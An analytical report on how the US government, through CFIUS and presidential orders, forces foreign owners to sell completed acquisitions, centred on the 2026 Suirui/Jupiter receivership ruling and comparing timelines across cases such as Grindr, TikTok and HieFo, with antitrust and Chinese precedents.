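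The court held that before the government takes such property, it must tell the owner what it intends to do, share the unclassified evidence it relied on, and give the owner a chance to rebut that evidence. It may keep classified evidence secret. The court sent the case back so that Ralls could get this process, and the two sides settled in 2015 without any court having ruled that the President was wrong about the wind farms.

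CFIUS then began sending "due process letters", which describe its concerns and as much of the unclassified information behind them as it can share. No court had tested these letters until the Suirui case, according to Freshfields.

### The 2026 ruling against Suirui

The government sued six days after the final deadline. It asked the court to declare that Suirui had violated the order, force a sale, and transfer Jupiter to a third party until the sale went through. The Department of Justice did not ask for a fine. Soon afterwards, it asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case is pending, to put a receiver in charge of Jupiter. A receiver is an outsider who runs a company under court supervision.

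To get a preliminary injunction, the government had to show that it was likely to win the case, that it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favored it. Judge Amir Ali granted the request on 26 May 2026.

The two sides agreed on almost everything that affected the likelihood of winning. According to the Congressional Research Service's account of the ruling, both accepted that no court could review the President's findings and that Suirui had not sold. That left the companies' claim that CFIUS had violated their right to due process.

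The judge first had to decide whether he could hear that claim. Section 721 sends challenges to the D.C. Circuit, and the Department of Justice argued that a company could not raise one in the trial court even as a defense. The companies replied that the rule covers only lawsuits that a company starts. They also cited a recent Supreme Court statement that barring defendants from attacking the legality of orders enforced against them "raises significant questions under the Due Process Clause". Judge Ali agreed with the companies. A buyer that the government sues can therefore raise constitutional defenses in the trial court, without starting a second case in the D.C. Circuit.

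The companies' defense was that CFIUS had given them only a summary of its evidence and that *Ralls* entitled them to the unclassified record. In a preliminary ruling, the judge found that the government would probably win on this issue, because the letters had disclosed both its concerns and the unclassified evidence behind them, and the companies had had a chance to answer. The disagreement is about how much detail a letter must contain. A summary may tell a company that CFIUS is worried about China Mobile's stake, for example, without showing it the documents it would need to check or dispute the point.

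The argument about harm was closer to the question of whether Suirui was dangerous. The court could not review the President's finding of a threat, but Judge Ali held that the government still needed evidence of irreparable harm to get an injunction. The companies said there could be no emergency, because Suirui had owned Jupiter for six years and the government had not shown that Suirui had done anything harmful in that time. They also argued that the government's delay in reviewing the deal and going to court suggested that it saw no imminent danger.

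The judge answered that the danger came from Suirui's control of Jupiter, so the government did not have to prove misconduct. On the delay, he found that the government had followed an orderly process and sued promptly once the last deadline passed. He did not fault the government for the time it had spent trying to arrange a voluntary sale.

The first answer seems right but incomplete. Six years without a known incident are some evidence that Suirui had no immediate plan to sabotage anything. They are weaker evidence against spying, since successful spying leaves little trace, and almost no evidence of what Suirui might do if Beijing gave it an order during a crisis. For the first four of those years, the government also didn't know about the deal, so it could hardly have acted.

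The claim of urgency is harder to reconcile with the Defense Department's own purchases. It bought Jupiter processors for a military installation again in March 2026, while government lawyers were asking the court for emergency relief. The access controls that Jupiter had adopted the previous July may have reassured officials. But if those controls made the products safe enough for a military base, the companies could fairly ask why the court needed to go further.

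Judge Ali reasoned that monitoring, reports or more time would all leave Suirui in control. He found that "no remedy short of" handing that control to a receiver would deal with the risk while the case went on. He accepted that receivership is an extraordinary measure and might disrupt the business, but Congress had already authorized a forced sale, which is more drastic. He also held Suirui partly responsible for any damage because it had had "extensive opportunities to divest", and he pointed to signs that it had not seriously tried to sell. It had limited the pool of potential buyers and coordinated with the Chinese government over any sale.

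The judge largely adopted the government's terms for the receivership. The companies had in effect given up the chance to propose milder terms because they insisted that Suirui stay in control. Suirui lost control of the company but remains its owner until the court decides on a final sale.

Section 721 doesn't mention receivers, so the judge had to work out what "appropriate relief" covered for an owner who would not leave. The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress could write specific remedies into the law for buyers who miss the deadline in a presidential order. That might save time in the next case, since the parties here argued for more than three months over who should run the company before the court had decided on a sale.

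Jupiter's location also helped the government. Jupiter is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, so an American judge could replace its management without cooperation from Beijing. Bradley Sharp, a restructuring specialist and the court-appointed receiver, told Jupiter's staff the next day that he had taken over. He then told Xia and Tong that they had "no authority" there.

### The appeal and the missing sale

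Suirui and Jupiter appealed within days (Mathur-Ashton, *Suirui And Jupiter Systems Appeal Injunction, Receiver Order*, 29 May 2026). They also asked Judge Ali to suspend the receivership during the appeal, but he refused on 3 June. A week later, they filed their formal answer to the lawsuit. In it, they denied any violation, repeated their due process defense, and claimed that the government was taking property without compensation and that the receivership went further than any legitimate security concern required.

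The case then proceeded in two courts. The trial court still has to decide whether and how to enforce the President's order permanently. The D.C. Circuit must decide the narrower question of whether the judge was right to appoint a receiver at this stage. It may still have to address the letters, because a preliminary injunction depends partly on who is likely to win.

Jupiter may not last long enough for either answer to matter. On 29 May, Jupiter Systems (2026) assured customers that it was "operating as usual". On 17 June, the receiver told the court that the company would run out of cash by the middle of July. It survived past that date, but barely. According to The Wire China's *Jupiter Systems Part II* (2026), published on 9 August, Jupiter had recently had less than $1 million in the bank and was on the verge of bankruptcy, and the only help it could find came from Suirui. That put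 the receiver in an odd position, since the court had appointed him to get Jupiter away from Suirui.

The Wire China's *Jupiter's Descent* (2026) reported the same day that the dispute was still going on. Thirteen months had passed since the President gave Suirui 120 days to sell. Loyaan Egal, a partner at the law firm Morgan Lewis, attributed the slow pace to due process and to the case being the first of its kind. Morgan Lewis' *Jupiter's Descent, The Wire China* (2026) quotes him as saying, "When anything is the first, it's usually not going to be the quickest."

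Later cases could well go faster, now that a judge has accepted the letters and shown that he will appoint a receiver. But the novelty of the case explains only part of the delay. CFIUS waited seven months for a filing, and the government then spent another seven on a sale that the owner may never have been free to make. Freshfields argues that voluntary sales are normally quicker and preserve more of the business's value, which is why CFIUS prefers them. In Suirui's case, that preference left the company in control for most of two years after the government had found the deal.

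## Which other completed deals were undone, and how long did it take?

Besides Jupiter and the Ralls wind farms, CFIUS or a President pushed foreign owners to give up six well-known purchases after closing. Two owners agreed to sell, and the other four received presidential orders. The quickest of those four sold within about two months of its order. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, took more than five years and still holds almost a fifth of the American business.

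### Two sales that no President ordered

Beijing Kunlun Tech, a Chinese games company, bought about 60 percent of the gay dating app Grindr in January 2016 and the rest in January 2018. It paid a total of roughly $245 million and filed neither purchase with CFIUS. Nobody has disclosed when CFIUS first contacted Kunlun, but by March 2019 the press had reported that it wanted Kunlun to sell. CFIUS never gave its reasons in public. Grindr held its users' locations and private messages, and some users' HIV status, so CFIUS was probably worried that a foreign government could use the data to blackmail officials or soldiers. In May 2019 Kunlun announced that it had agreed with the US government to sell Grindr by the end of June 2020. On 6 March 2020 it named San Vicente Acquisition as the buyer, at a price of roughly $608.5 million, according to JD Supra's *CFIUS Update*. The sale closed that June.

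The other agreed sale was of PatientsLikeMe, a website where people with serious illnesses compare symptoms and treatments. iCarbonX, a health-data company in Shenzhen, took a majority stake in January 2017 as part of an investment of more than $100 million. By April 2019 the press was reporting that CFIUS had told iCarbonX to sell. CFIUS again published no reasons, though the most likely reason is the members' health records. UnitedHealth Group, the American insurer, bought the company in June 2019 for an undisclosed price. The dates of CFIUS's first contact and of any agreement are unknown.

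JD Supra says CFIUS "ordered" both divestitures. The word fairly describes the pressure on the owners, but it is legally inaccurate because only the President can prohibit a deal. An owner who expects the President to rule against it has good reasons to settle first. Kunlun got about 13 months to find a buyer, whereas the presidential orders described below allowed between 90 and 180 days.

Sales agreed with CFIUS are also much harder for outsiders to see than sales ordered by the president. The government publishes presidential orders in the Federal Register but keeps CFIUS agreements confidential. Kunlun's agreement became public because the company is listed on a Chinese stock exchange and had to inform its shareholders. If a private company had owned Grindr, the public might have learned only that the app had a new owner.

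### StayNTouch

On the day Kunlun announced its buyer, President Trump ordered another Chinese company, the hotel software maker Beijing Shiji Information Technology, to sell StayNTouch, an American rival. Shiji first invested in StayNTouch in 2016 and bought the whole company in September 2018, according to Thompson Hine's *President Trump Orders Unwinding of 2018 Chinese Acquisition of U.S. Company* (2020). The price was reportedly $35 million.

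How CFIUS came to review the deal is not public. Hogan Lovells' *President Trump Orders Chinese Company to Divest Ownership* (2020) infers that CFIUS either asked for a filing after closing or opened a review itself. The order named no specific risk, but it cut off Shiji's access to hotel guests' data. *Executive Order Requires Beijing Shiji Information Technology to Unwind Acquisition of StayNTouch* (2020), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that guest data was the main concern. A record of who stayed in which hotel, and when, could help an intelligence service track people.

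Shiji said it would comply, reluctantly. Yicai Global's *China Shiji IT Plunges to Limit as US Forces Its Sale* reported that Shiji's shares fell by the daily limit of 10 percent on the next trading day. The order allowed 120 days, until 4 July 2020, during a pandemic that had emptied hotels. An extension moved the deadline to 2 October, according to ChinaTravelNews (2020).

On 1 September, Shiji Group (2020) announced an agreement to sell StayNTouch to MCR, a large American hotel owner, for $46 million, part of which depended on StayNTouch's later results. Horatio Partners (2020), which advised Shiji, expected the sale to close by 30 September, a little under seven months after the order.

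### Musical.ly and TikTok

ByteDance, a Chinese internet company, bought the lip-sync video app Musical.ly in November 2017 and merged it into TikTok the following year. CFIUS appears not to have reviewed the purchase before it closed, according to Thompson Hine's *President Trump Orders Chinese Company ByteDance to Divest Its Holdings in TikTok* (2020). A senator later asked for a review, and by November 2019 the press was reporting that CFIUS was looking into the deal. The concern was what a Chinese owner might do with data on American users.

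President Trump prohibited the purchase on 14 August 2020, on the Committee's unanimous recommendation. Musical.ly no longer existed as a separate app, so the order covered the assets ByteDance used to run TikTok in the United States and any data obtained from American users of either app. ByteDance had 90 days to divest, and a clause quoted in Benton Institute's *Order Regarding the Acquisition of Musical.ly by ByteDance Ltd* allowed an extension of up to 30 days.

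Two days before the 90-day deadline, TikTok and ByteDance (2020) asked a federal appeals court to review the order. The government let the deadline pass without forcing a sale, and the court put the case on hold after President Biden took office. Global Trade Alert's *The U.S. Administration orders that Chinese technology company ByteDance Ltd. divest* (2020) lists the order as in force with no revocation date, but a trade-policy database cannot establish the order's legal status.

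Changing TikTok's ownership required a separate law. In 2024 Congress voted to ban the app unless ByteDance sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), while the White House negotiated terms with the Chinese government. The two governments had a deal in principle by September 2025. A new joint venture took over the American business by 22 January 2026, one day before the latest deadline, according to Caixin Global's *TikTok Completes US Spinoff to Keep App Online* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2025) had put the business's value at about $14 billion.

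ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of the joint venture, according to Media Confidential's *Long Legal Saga Ends* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The exit is incomplete by the standard of the 2020 order, which required ByteDance to give up everything. Berg (2026), in *TikTok Seals Joint Venture Deal For US Operations*, describes the sale as a way to comply with Congress's mandate. The litigation also continues. In April 2026, the petitioners in *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) were asking a court to let them revise a case they had brought under the 2024 law.

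TikTok is therefore a poor example of what Section 721 can achieve. The President used the power in full against a very large company, but almost nothing happened for more than four years. Although his order put the demand for a sale on record, ByteDance gave up its majority only after Congress threatened to remove the app from the American market. Even then, the sale depended on Beijing's approval.

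### The land near a missile base

In June 2022, MineOne, a British Virgin Islands company majority-owned by Chinese nationals, bought land in Cheyenne, Wyoming, where it built a cryptocurrency mine. The site was within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which controls some of the US's intercontinental nuclear missiles. CFIUS learned of the purchase from a public tip, and MineOne filed only after the non-notified team had investigated.

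The government objected to the mine's equipment as well as its location. Cryptocurrency mines use many specialized computers, often foreign-made, and officials believed some of this equipment could help with surveillance. On 13 May 2024, President Biden ordered MineOne to remove the equipment within 90 days and sell the land within 120 days.

CleanSpark, an American bitcoin miner, had announced a few days earlier that it would buy the site. MineOne had until 10 September 2024 to sell, but the date it completed its exit is unconfirmed.

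### HieFo and the EMCORE chip business

HieFo is the most recent case and the smallest. EMCORE, a New Jersey company that makes navigation equipment, wanted to get rid of a chip business it had already discontinued. The business made optical chips from indium phosphide, a semiconductor, at a plant in Alhambra, California. Former EMCORE employees formed HieFo to buy it, and the deal closed on 30 April 2024. EMCORE (2024) gave the price as $2.92 million, with $1 million paid in advance and the rest at closing, plus some liabilities that HieFo took on. (Hogan Lovells' *U.S. forces divestment by Chinese-owned chip manufacturer* puts it at about $2.8 million, but the seller's own figure is probably the better one.)

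HieFo filed only after the non-notified team had investigated, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Statement on the President’s Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests*. The statement does not say when the team first made contact. It names two risks: access to EMCORE's intellectual property and know-how, and the chance that HieFo might divert the supply of indium phosphide chips away from the United States. EMCORE's *A Brief Update Regarding Recent Headlines* says that HieFo could not resolve the government's concerns about who owned and controlled it.

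Two former EMCORE managers founded HieFo, a Delaware company with a factory in California. President Trump's order of 2 January 2026 says only that "a citizen of the People's Republic of China" controlled it and does not name this person, as The Spokesman-Review's *Trump blocks chips deal, cites security, China-related concerns* pointed out. CFIUS can have authority over a deal even if the buyer is neither a Chinese company nor the Chinese state.

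HieFo had 180 days to sell, until 1 July 2026. Many of the other terms in the White House order, *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation*, resemble those for Jupiter, including weekly reports and 30 days for CFIUS to object to a buyer. The access rules differ. Suirui's staff had to stop using Jupiter's confidential information, but HieFo's own employees ran the chip plant, so the order let them keep working and kept outsiders away from the technology.

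HieFo has been sold to Semtech, an American chip company that sells to data centers. On 3 March 2026, 60 days after the order, Semtech (2026) announced that it had bought HieFo for about $34 million in cash and that CFIUS had not objected. A standard legal passage in the announcement refers to the "pending acquisition", but Semtech also says there that integration is already under way. Under the order, the divestment is officially complete only when CFIUS confirms this in writing, and it has 90 days to do so after HieFo certifies the sale. Neither CFIUS nor HieFo seems to have published that confirmation.

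Semtech paid more than 11 times what HieFo had paid for the EMCORE assets less than two years earlier. The two prices are not quite comparable, because Semtech bought the whole company, including anything HieFo had added. AI data centers had also greatly increased demand for optical chips, so a buyer was easier to find than it was for Jupiter.

HieFo may well have been looking for a buyer before the order. CFIUS normally had 30 days to object, so it would have had to receive Semtech's name by about 1 February. That would have left HieFo only a month to find a buyer if it had started looking after the order. The order also refers to the members of HieFo's board "as of November 26, 2025", which suggests officials were working on its terms at least five weeks before the President signed it.

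### How long did each one take?

The first table gives the dates for these six cases and Jupiter. Where the date of CFIUS's first contact with the parties is unknown, the table gives the date of the earliest press reports, if there were any.

| Deal | Closed | First known CFIUS contact | Order or agreement to sell | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunlun / Grindr | January 2016 (about 60%); January 2018 (rest) | Unknown; press reports March 2019 | Agreement, May 2019 | June 2020 |
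| iCarbonX / PatientsLikeMe | January 2017 | Unknown; press reports April 2019 | Agreement, date unknown | June 2019 |
| ByteDance / Musical.ly | November 2017 | Unknown; press reports November 2019 | Order, 14 August 2020 | 22 January 2026, partial |
| Shiji / StayNTouch | September 2018 | Unknown | Order, 6 March 2020 | Expected by 30 September 2020 |
| Suirui / Jupiter | 28 February 2020 | 27 March 2024 | Order, 8 July 2025 | Not sold by 9 August 2026 |
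| MineOne / Cheyenne land | June 2022 | Unknown | Order, 13 May 2024 | Unconfirmed |
| HieFo / EMCORE chips | 30 April 2024 | Unknown | Order, 2 January 2026 | By 3 March 2026 |

The second table shows the time between these dates, rounded to the nearest month. For Grindr, the count starts at the first purchase, because that was when Kunlun took control. The StayNTouch figures are based on the assumption that the sale closed when Shiji's adviser expected.

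| Deal | Closing to order or agreement | Order or agreement to exit | Closing to exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grindr | 40 | 13 | 53 |
| PatientsLikeMe | unknown | unknown | 29 |
| Musical.ly | 33 | 65 | 98 |
| StayNTouch | 18 | 7 | 24 |
| Jupiter | 64 | more than 13 | more than 77 |
| MineOne | 23 | unknown | unknown |
| HieFo | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| **Median** | **28** | **13** | **41** |
| **Range** | **18 to 64** | **2 to 65** | **22 to 98** |

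The medians include Jupiter, although its sale is unfinished, because its rank among the cases is already clear enough. Leaving it out would make forced sales look faster than they are. The median time from order to exit would still be 13 months if ByteDance's partial exit counted as unfinished.

The median of 41 months from closing to exit is less certain. If MineOne met its September 2024 deadline, it took 27 months, and including it would lower the median to 29. Counting Grindr from January 2018 instead of 2016 would have the same effect. So a typical published case took about two and a half to three and a half years to undo, and the slowest took more than eight.

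In most of these cases, we can't tell whether CFIUS was slow to find the deal or slow to act on it. Only Jupiter has an exact date of first contact, 49 months after closing and 15 months before the order. The formal procedure can explain only a small part of the delays, since it normally takes at most 105 days and even the StayNTouch order took 18 months.

Longer deadlines did not mean slower exits. HieFo had the longest deadline of any of the orders and exited fastest, while ByteDance had the shortest and took longest. Whether Beijing had to approve the sale seems to matter more. It was closely involved in the sales of TikTok and Jupiter, the two slowest cases, and there is little sign that it intervened over StayNTouch or HieFo. There are too few cases to rule out other explanations, such as TikTok's size or Jupiter's shortage of cash.

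### How many presidential orders have there been?

Law firms count the presidential orders differently. Covington's *President Trump Orders Divestiture of StayNTouch, Inc. by Shiji Group of China* (2020) calls the StayNTouch order the sixth in history, and O'Melveny's *President Trump Orders Chinese Company to Divest Acquisition* (2020) agrees, adding that it was President Trump's third. But Cleary Gottlieb describes the HieFo order, issued almost six years later, as the second.

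The numbers are consistent once it is clear what each firm is counting. From the 1988 statute to January 2026, Presidents prohibited 11 transactions under Section 721:

- Seven prohibitions applied to purchases that had already closed: an aircraft parts maker called MAMCO (1990), the Ralls wind farms (2012), StayNTouch and Musical.ly (both 2020), MineOne's land (2024), Jupiter (2025) and HieFo (2026).
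- Four stopped deals that were still pending, for Aixtron (2016), Lattice Semiconductor (2017), Qualcomm (2018) and US Steel (January 2025). President Trump later allowed the US Steel deal under conditions, so a count of lasting prohibitions would leave it out.

StayNTouch is sixth on the full list. HieFo is eleventh on that list and seventh among the completed purchases. Cleary Gottlieb calls HieFo the "second" because it counts only forced sales in President Trump's second term, and Jupiter was the first of those.

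Paul, Weiss' *Order Requires Chinese Acquirer to Divest From US Technology Company* suggests a possible shift toward forcing companies to undo completed deals. It compares the two divestment orders of 2025 and 2026 with only two prohibitions in the entire Biden term. But one of President Biden's two concerned US Steel, a deal that had not closed, so only one applied to a completed deal. There were also two divestment orders within about five months in 2020, followed by none for almost four years. With so few orders, two close together are weak evidence of a new policy.

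The buyers in all seven completed deals had Chinese owners, and six of them had apparently closed without filing. The exception was the buyer of MAMCO, which notified CFIUS before closing. The law applies to buyers from any country, but Presidents have so far used it to undo completed deals only when the buyer was Chinese. These cases therefore don't show how long it would take to remove a British or Japanese owner who resisted.

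### Why the published cases are a selected sample

CFIUS requested 78 filings for unfiled deals between 2020 and 2025, but presidents issued only five orders against such deals between March 2020 and January 2026. The earliest of those orders probably didn't begin with one of the 78 requests. Even if all five did, the outcomes of more than 70 other requests would be mostly unknown, and some may have led to sales without a presidential order, as with PatientsLikeMe.

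The forced sales we know about probably took longer than average. An owner who cooperates and sells within a few months has little reason to announce that the government required the sale, while an owner who fights ends up with a public presidential order and perhaps a lawsuit.

The figures for the time before an order have the opposite problem, because they include only the deals that CFIUS found. A risky purchase from 2016 that nobody has noticed doesn't count toward the median. Recent purchases add to this bias. A deal that closed in 2023 cannot yet have gone 64 months without an order, as Jupiter did, so the table can include only deals from that year that CFIUS caught fairly quickly.

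## What does a forced sale restore, and what does it not?

Once a forced sale closes, the new owner appoints the company's managers, decides who can log in to its systems and chooses who gets its products. The sale doesn't undo what happened under the old owner. If the old owner's engineers copied a database or learned how to make a chip, they still have the copy or the skill. Equipment that customers installed before the sale is still running, and the staff who left may not come back.

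How much this matters depends on what the old owner obtained, and there is little evidence of that. Grindr, Jupiter and HieFo are the best-documented cases. Grindr is the only one with fairly firm reports that people in China had access to sensitive material, and there is no public evidence of misuse in any of the three.

### Control passes to a new owner

A forced sale rarely returns a company to its previous owner. EMCORE, for example, had already discontinued the chip business that it sold to HieFo. By the time the President ordered HieFo to sell, an investor called Velocity One had bought EMCORE itself, in February 2025, according to EMCORE. The government instead looks for a new owner it trusts, so the result depends on how well it can check the buyer.

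The Grindr sale shows how difficult that can be. CFIUS asked whether Ding'an Fei, an adviser to the Chinese seller, had ties to the investors trying to buy the app. In March 2020 the parties answered in writing that he had never done business with them in a personal capacity. But Reuters reported the following year that fundraising documents had named Fei as part of the effort to buy Grindr. Fei had also sat on the board of a restaurant company whose chief executive was James Lu, one of the buyers and later Grindr's chairman.

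The buyers' spokesman said that CFIUS had received a complete and accurate account before it approved the sale. The report does not show that the Chinese seller kept any influence over Grindr. Still, CFIUS had asked the right question and apparently got a misleading answer. Lawyers told Reuters that they knew of no case in which CFIUS had reopened a review over false statements.

Future supply is easier to recover. The Treasury feared that HieFo might divert chips away from the United States, but did not say that it had diverted any. Semtech now owns the business and decides where the chips go, so the sale largely removed that risk.

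### What Grindr's engineers in Beijing could see

In February 2018, Kunlun merged some of Grindr's operations with its own and began laying off most of the app's 30 engineers in Los Angeles, according to BuzzFeed News. Engineers in Beijing took over much of the work, which gave them access to users' photos, private messages and HIV status.

The access lasted several months, according to Reuters' sources, as summarized in Engadget's *Grindr's owner gave staff access to sensitive user data* (2019). CFIUS told the company to cut off the access by September 2018. Grindr's staff had to stop using the Chinese messaging service WeChat for company business, and outside auditors interviewed some of them about how the company handled user data. Kunlun closed the Beijing office in February 2019.

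These reports rely on unnamed sources, but they agree with each other, so the access seems well established. However, Reuters found no evidence that the Chinese government had obtained any of the data, according to Global Dating Insights' *Beijing Engineers Had Access to Grindr Database, Says Reuters*. The fear that Beijing would use the data against American soldiers or officials therefore remains unconfirmed.

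Emails from July 2018 made that fear more plausible. Grindr's president, Scott Chen, wrote to subordinates about working with a researcher from China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention who was interested in the app's data. He added that the company was "interested in Chinese government relationship". Grindr later said the discussion had been preliminary and that it had never engaged such a researcher.

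CFIUS reportedly assumes that the Chinese government may use any data a Chinese company holds. That may be a sensible rule for a security agency, because an engineer with legitimate access can copy a database without leaving clear evidence of theft. But it also means CFIUS can order a sale without establishing whether anyone took data, so the public can't tell whether the sale came before any data was taken.

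The order to cut off access probably did more to protect users than the sale did, because it took effect about 21 months before Kunlun gave up the app. The sale made the protection more durable, since an owner that has agreed not to look at a database might later change its mind. Neither step could recover any copy made in early 2018. A user's location on a particular evening would have lost most of its value by the time of the sale, but a user's HIV status would not.

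Grindr itself lost staff, and one former employee told BuzzFeed News that the damage to the organization would probably be "irreparable". That is hard to reconcile with the company's own figures, which show that daily users rose from 3.3 million to more than 4.5 million, or with Kunlun's later sale of the app for more than twice what it had paid. Kunlun had also dismissed the Los Angeles engineers before anyone ordered it to sell, and the sale could not bring back the team that had built the business.

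### Know-how and installed equipment

The Treasury also worried about HieFo's access to EMCORE's know-how. A seller can hand over patents and machines, but expertise stays with the people who have it, and some people at HieFo had it before the deal. Genzao Zhang, a HieFo co-founder, had been EMCORE's vice president of engineering, according to The Spokesman-Review.

So blocking the deal in 2024 would not have protected all of this know-how either. The purchase did give the founders and whoever controlled HieFo a working factory and a chance to develop the technology further. The order took the factory away from them after 20 months, but they kept whatever they had learned there.

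Jupiter's main problem was the equipment it had already sold to the military. A sale would change who writes future software updates and chooses suppliers, but it would not fix a flaw in a processor the Army bought in 2023. The President's order does not require anyone to recall, inspect or replace equipment, which leaves that work to each customer.

Nobody has shown publicly that such a flaw exists. The dispute over Jupiter's source code matters because anyone with the code can search it for weaknesses in machines already running. If Suirui did get the code, it could still use the code after a sale.

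Suirui will also keep some of what it built. The President's order (*Regarding the Acquisition of Jupiter Systems, LLC by Suirui International Co., Limited*, Federal Register, 2025) exempts from the sale anything that Jupiter's Asian subsidiaries acquired or created after closing, once CFIUS has verified it. After closing, the Shenzhen subsidiary applied for 11 Chinese patents on display screens and video processing, according to The Wire China. Its research team can go on working for Suirui, and presumably learned something from several years inside Jupiter's business, although the companies told CFIUS that most of the subsidiary's employees had no access to Jupiter's software code.

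### Destroying the copies, and proving it

Presidents know that a sale leaves copies behind, so the Jupiter and HieFo orders ban access until the sale is complete, require copies to be destroyed or handed over, and provide for audits.

The access ban on Suirui covers source code, technical information, computer systems, products, records and American facilities. The ban is fairly easy to check because Jupiter runs the systems and its administrators can close accounts and read the logs.

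After the sale, Suirui must certify that it and its affiliates have destroyed or transferred all the intellectual property and nonpublic source code they had to give up, including copies. CFIUS can require an audit at the companies' expense. The order does not expressly require Suirui and its affiliates to destroy copies of the sales records that Suirui's founder had wanted, though some of those records may count as intellectual property.

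Verifying the destruction is much harder than verifying the ban. An auditor can search the servers, laptops and backups that a company discloses and look for signs of large transfers, but no search can prove that an engineer did not take a copy home.

Suirui's headquarters are in Beijing, which makes it harder to check whether the company kept a copy. The order lets American officials enter premises, inspect computers and copy records, but only at facilities in the United States. The separate clause on audits has no such limit, though an auditor in China would need Suirui's cooperation and probably the Chinese government's permission. CFIUS must finish its checks within 90 days of the certification. If a copy turns up after that, Suirui may have few American assets left for the US government to threaten.

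The White House's HieFo order has nearly the same terms as the Suirui order, but HieFo's factory and staff were in California, where officials could visit and interview people. The terms therefore gave the government much more assurance about HieFo than they can about Suirui.

### How merger law met the same problem

American antitrust law had a similar problem by the 1960s. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, but companies generally did not have to notify the government before merging. The government often sued after closing, won several years later, and then had to re-create a company that the buyer had already absorbed.

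*The Antimerger Law* (1969), by the economist Kenneth Elzinga, examined what these victories achieved in 39 cases where the government had obtained relief against a merger. Elzinga judged the relief by whether it had re-established an independent company that could survive and compete, and by how long this had taken. He considered it deficient or unsuccessful in the large majority of cases. Some orders made the buyer sell only part of what it had acquired, and some of the assets went to firms that were unlikely to restore the lost competition.

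Elzinga used his own judgment about what counted as a viable competitor. Another economist might have classified some cases differently, but it would be hard to reverse the overall result that way. However, he was measuring competition, and an order that failed his test could still satisfy a security agency. For example, if a foreign buyer broke up an acquired company and sold the pieces to several American firms, the sales would not restore a competitor, but they would end the foreign owner's control.

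The El Paso Natural Gas case became the standard example of delay. El Paso, which supplied gas to California, acquired Pacific Northwest Pipeline in 1957. Pacific Northwest had never sold gas in California, but El Paso had cut its own price when Pacific Northwest tried to win a large customer there. The government sued within months of the acquisition. In 1964 the Supreme Court held that the merger was illegal and ordered El Paso to divest "without delay".

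The divestiture took another ten years. The parties first had to decide what a restored Pacific Northwest should look like, because the gas market and El Paso's reserves had changed since 1957. In 1967 the Supreme Court rejected a settlement partly because it would have given the new company too little gas. The Court said the new company needed a share of reserves at least as large as Pacific Northwest had held when it was independent, and a fair part of the reserves El Paso had developed since the merger. The new pipeline company began operating separately in 1974, almost 17 years after the government sued.

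Supporters of reform cited the El Paso case when Congress debated the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. The House Judiciary Committee described how a buyer replaces or sells an acquired company's assets during litigation, moves or dismisses its staff, and merges its technology with the buyer's own. By the time the government wins, the company it wanted to save may no longer exist.

Congress responded by requiring a waiting period before large deals could close. Under the 1976 law, the parties to a merger above certain size thresholds must notify both the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, and may not close for 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer. If either agency asks for more information, the waiting period now normally extends until 30 days after the parties supply it. An agency that still objects must go to court to block the deal, and companies that close early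 face a fine for every day of the violation.

The law therefore gives the government time to act while the two businesses are still separate. The agencies can also challenge a merger after it closes, even if they cleared it under Hart-Scott-Rodino or it was too small to report.

### Do divestitures work better now?

The FTC has twice studied how its divestiture orders turned out. Its 1999 study examined 37 divestitures under orders from 1990 to 1994 and found that 28 of the buyers were operating successfully in the market. Buyers succeeded more often when they received an ongoing business (19 of 22) than when they received only selected assets (nine of 15). Its 2017 study, of orders from 2006 to 2012, found the same pattern. All sales of ongoing businesses succeeded, compared with about 70 percent of sales of selected assets.

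These results are much better than Elzinga's, and advance notice is probably one reason. The FTC could usually settle what the companies would sell before they combined their operations. The studies are therefore weaker evidence about forcing the sale of a company that its buyer has run for four years. The FTC was also evaluating its own work, though it interviewed buyers and competitors.

Antitrust enforcers still undo some completed mergers. Bazaarvoice, which runs software for customer reviews on shopping sites, bought its main rival, PowerReviews, for about $168 million in June 2012. Hart-Scott-Rodino did not require the companies to report the deal. The Department of Justice sued seven months later and won in January 2014, and Bazaarvoice sold PowerReviews that July for $30 million.

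A sale alone would not have been enough, because Bazaarvoice had meanwhile built up its own network at its rival's expense. The court also made Bazaarvoice share that network with the new owner for several years, and barred it from using trade-secret claims to stop its staff from joining PowerReviews. An order can evidently help rebuild a software company, at least when the former owner is an American firm that a court can supervise. The fall in price suggests that PowerReviews had lost much of its value, although Bazaarvoice may have overpaid for it.

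Sometimes the government wins a merger case and decides not to break up the merger. Evanston Northwestern Healthcare, a hospital group near Chicago, bought Highland Park Hospital in 2000. The FTC held in 2007 that the merger had raised prices, but it did not order a sale, because the hospitals had been integrated for seven years and separating them could have harmed patients. Instead, it told the group to set up separate teams to negotiate with insurers.

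Breaking up a merger that raises prices helps future customers even if it comes late, because the harm continues for as long as the merger lasts. However well the government carries it out, a late forced sale after a CFIUS review does less good if the foreign owner has copied a database, because much of the harm was done on the first day.

### China's order against Meta and Manus

In April 2026, China ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook, to undo its purchase of Manus, a deal whose value lay almost entirely in people and code. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision. Its parent company began in China, but in 2025 Manus closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. Meta announced in late December that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January, and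 the country's main planning agency then told the parties to withdraw from the deal, according to Reuters' *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

By then Manus's staff had moved into Meta's offices in Singapore. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reported that Meta had also built Manus's technology into some of its own products. A person briefed on the order told the Financial Times that "it's hard to unwind a done deal" and that the order was mostly a warning to others.

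The separation went further than that person expected. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by mid-June. On 11 August, less than four months after the order, Manus said it was becoming an independent business again. That was faster than the exit under every presidential order with a known exit date except the one against HieFo.

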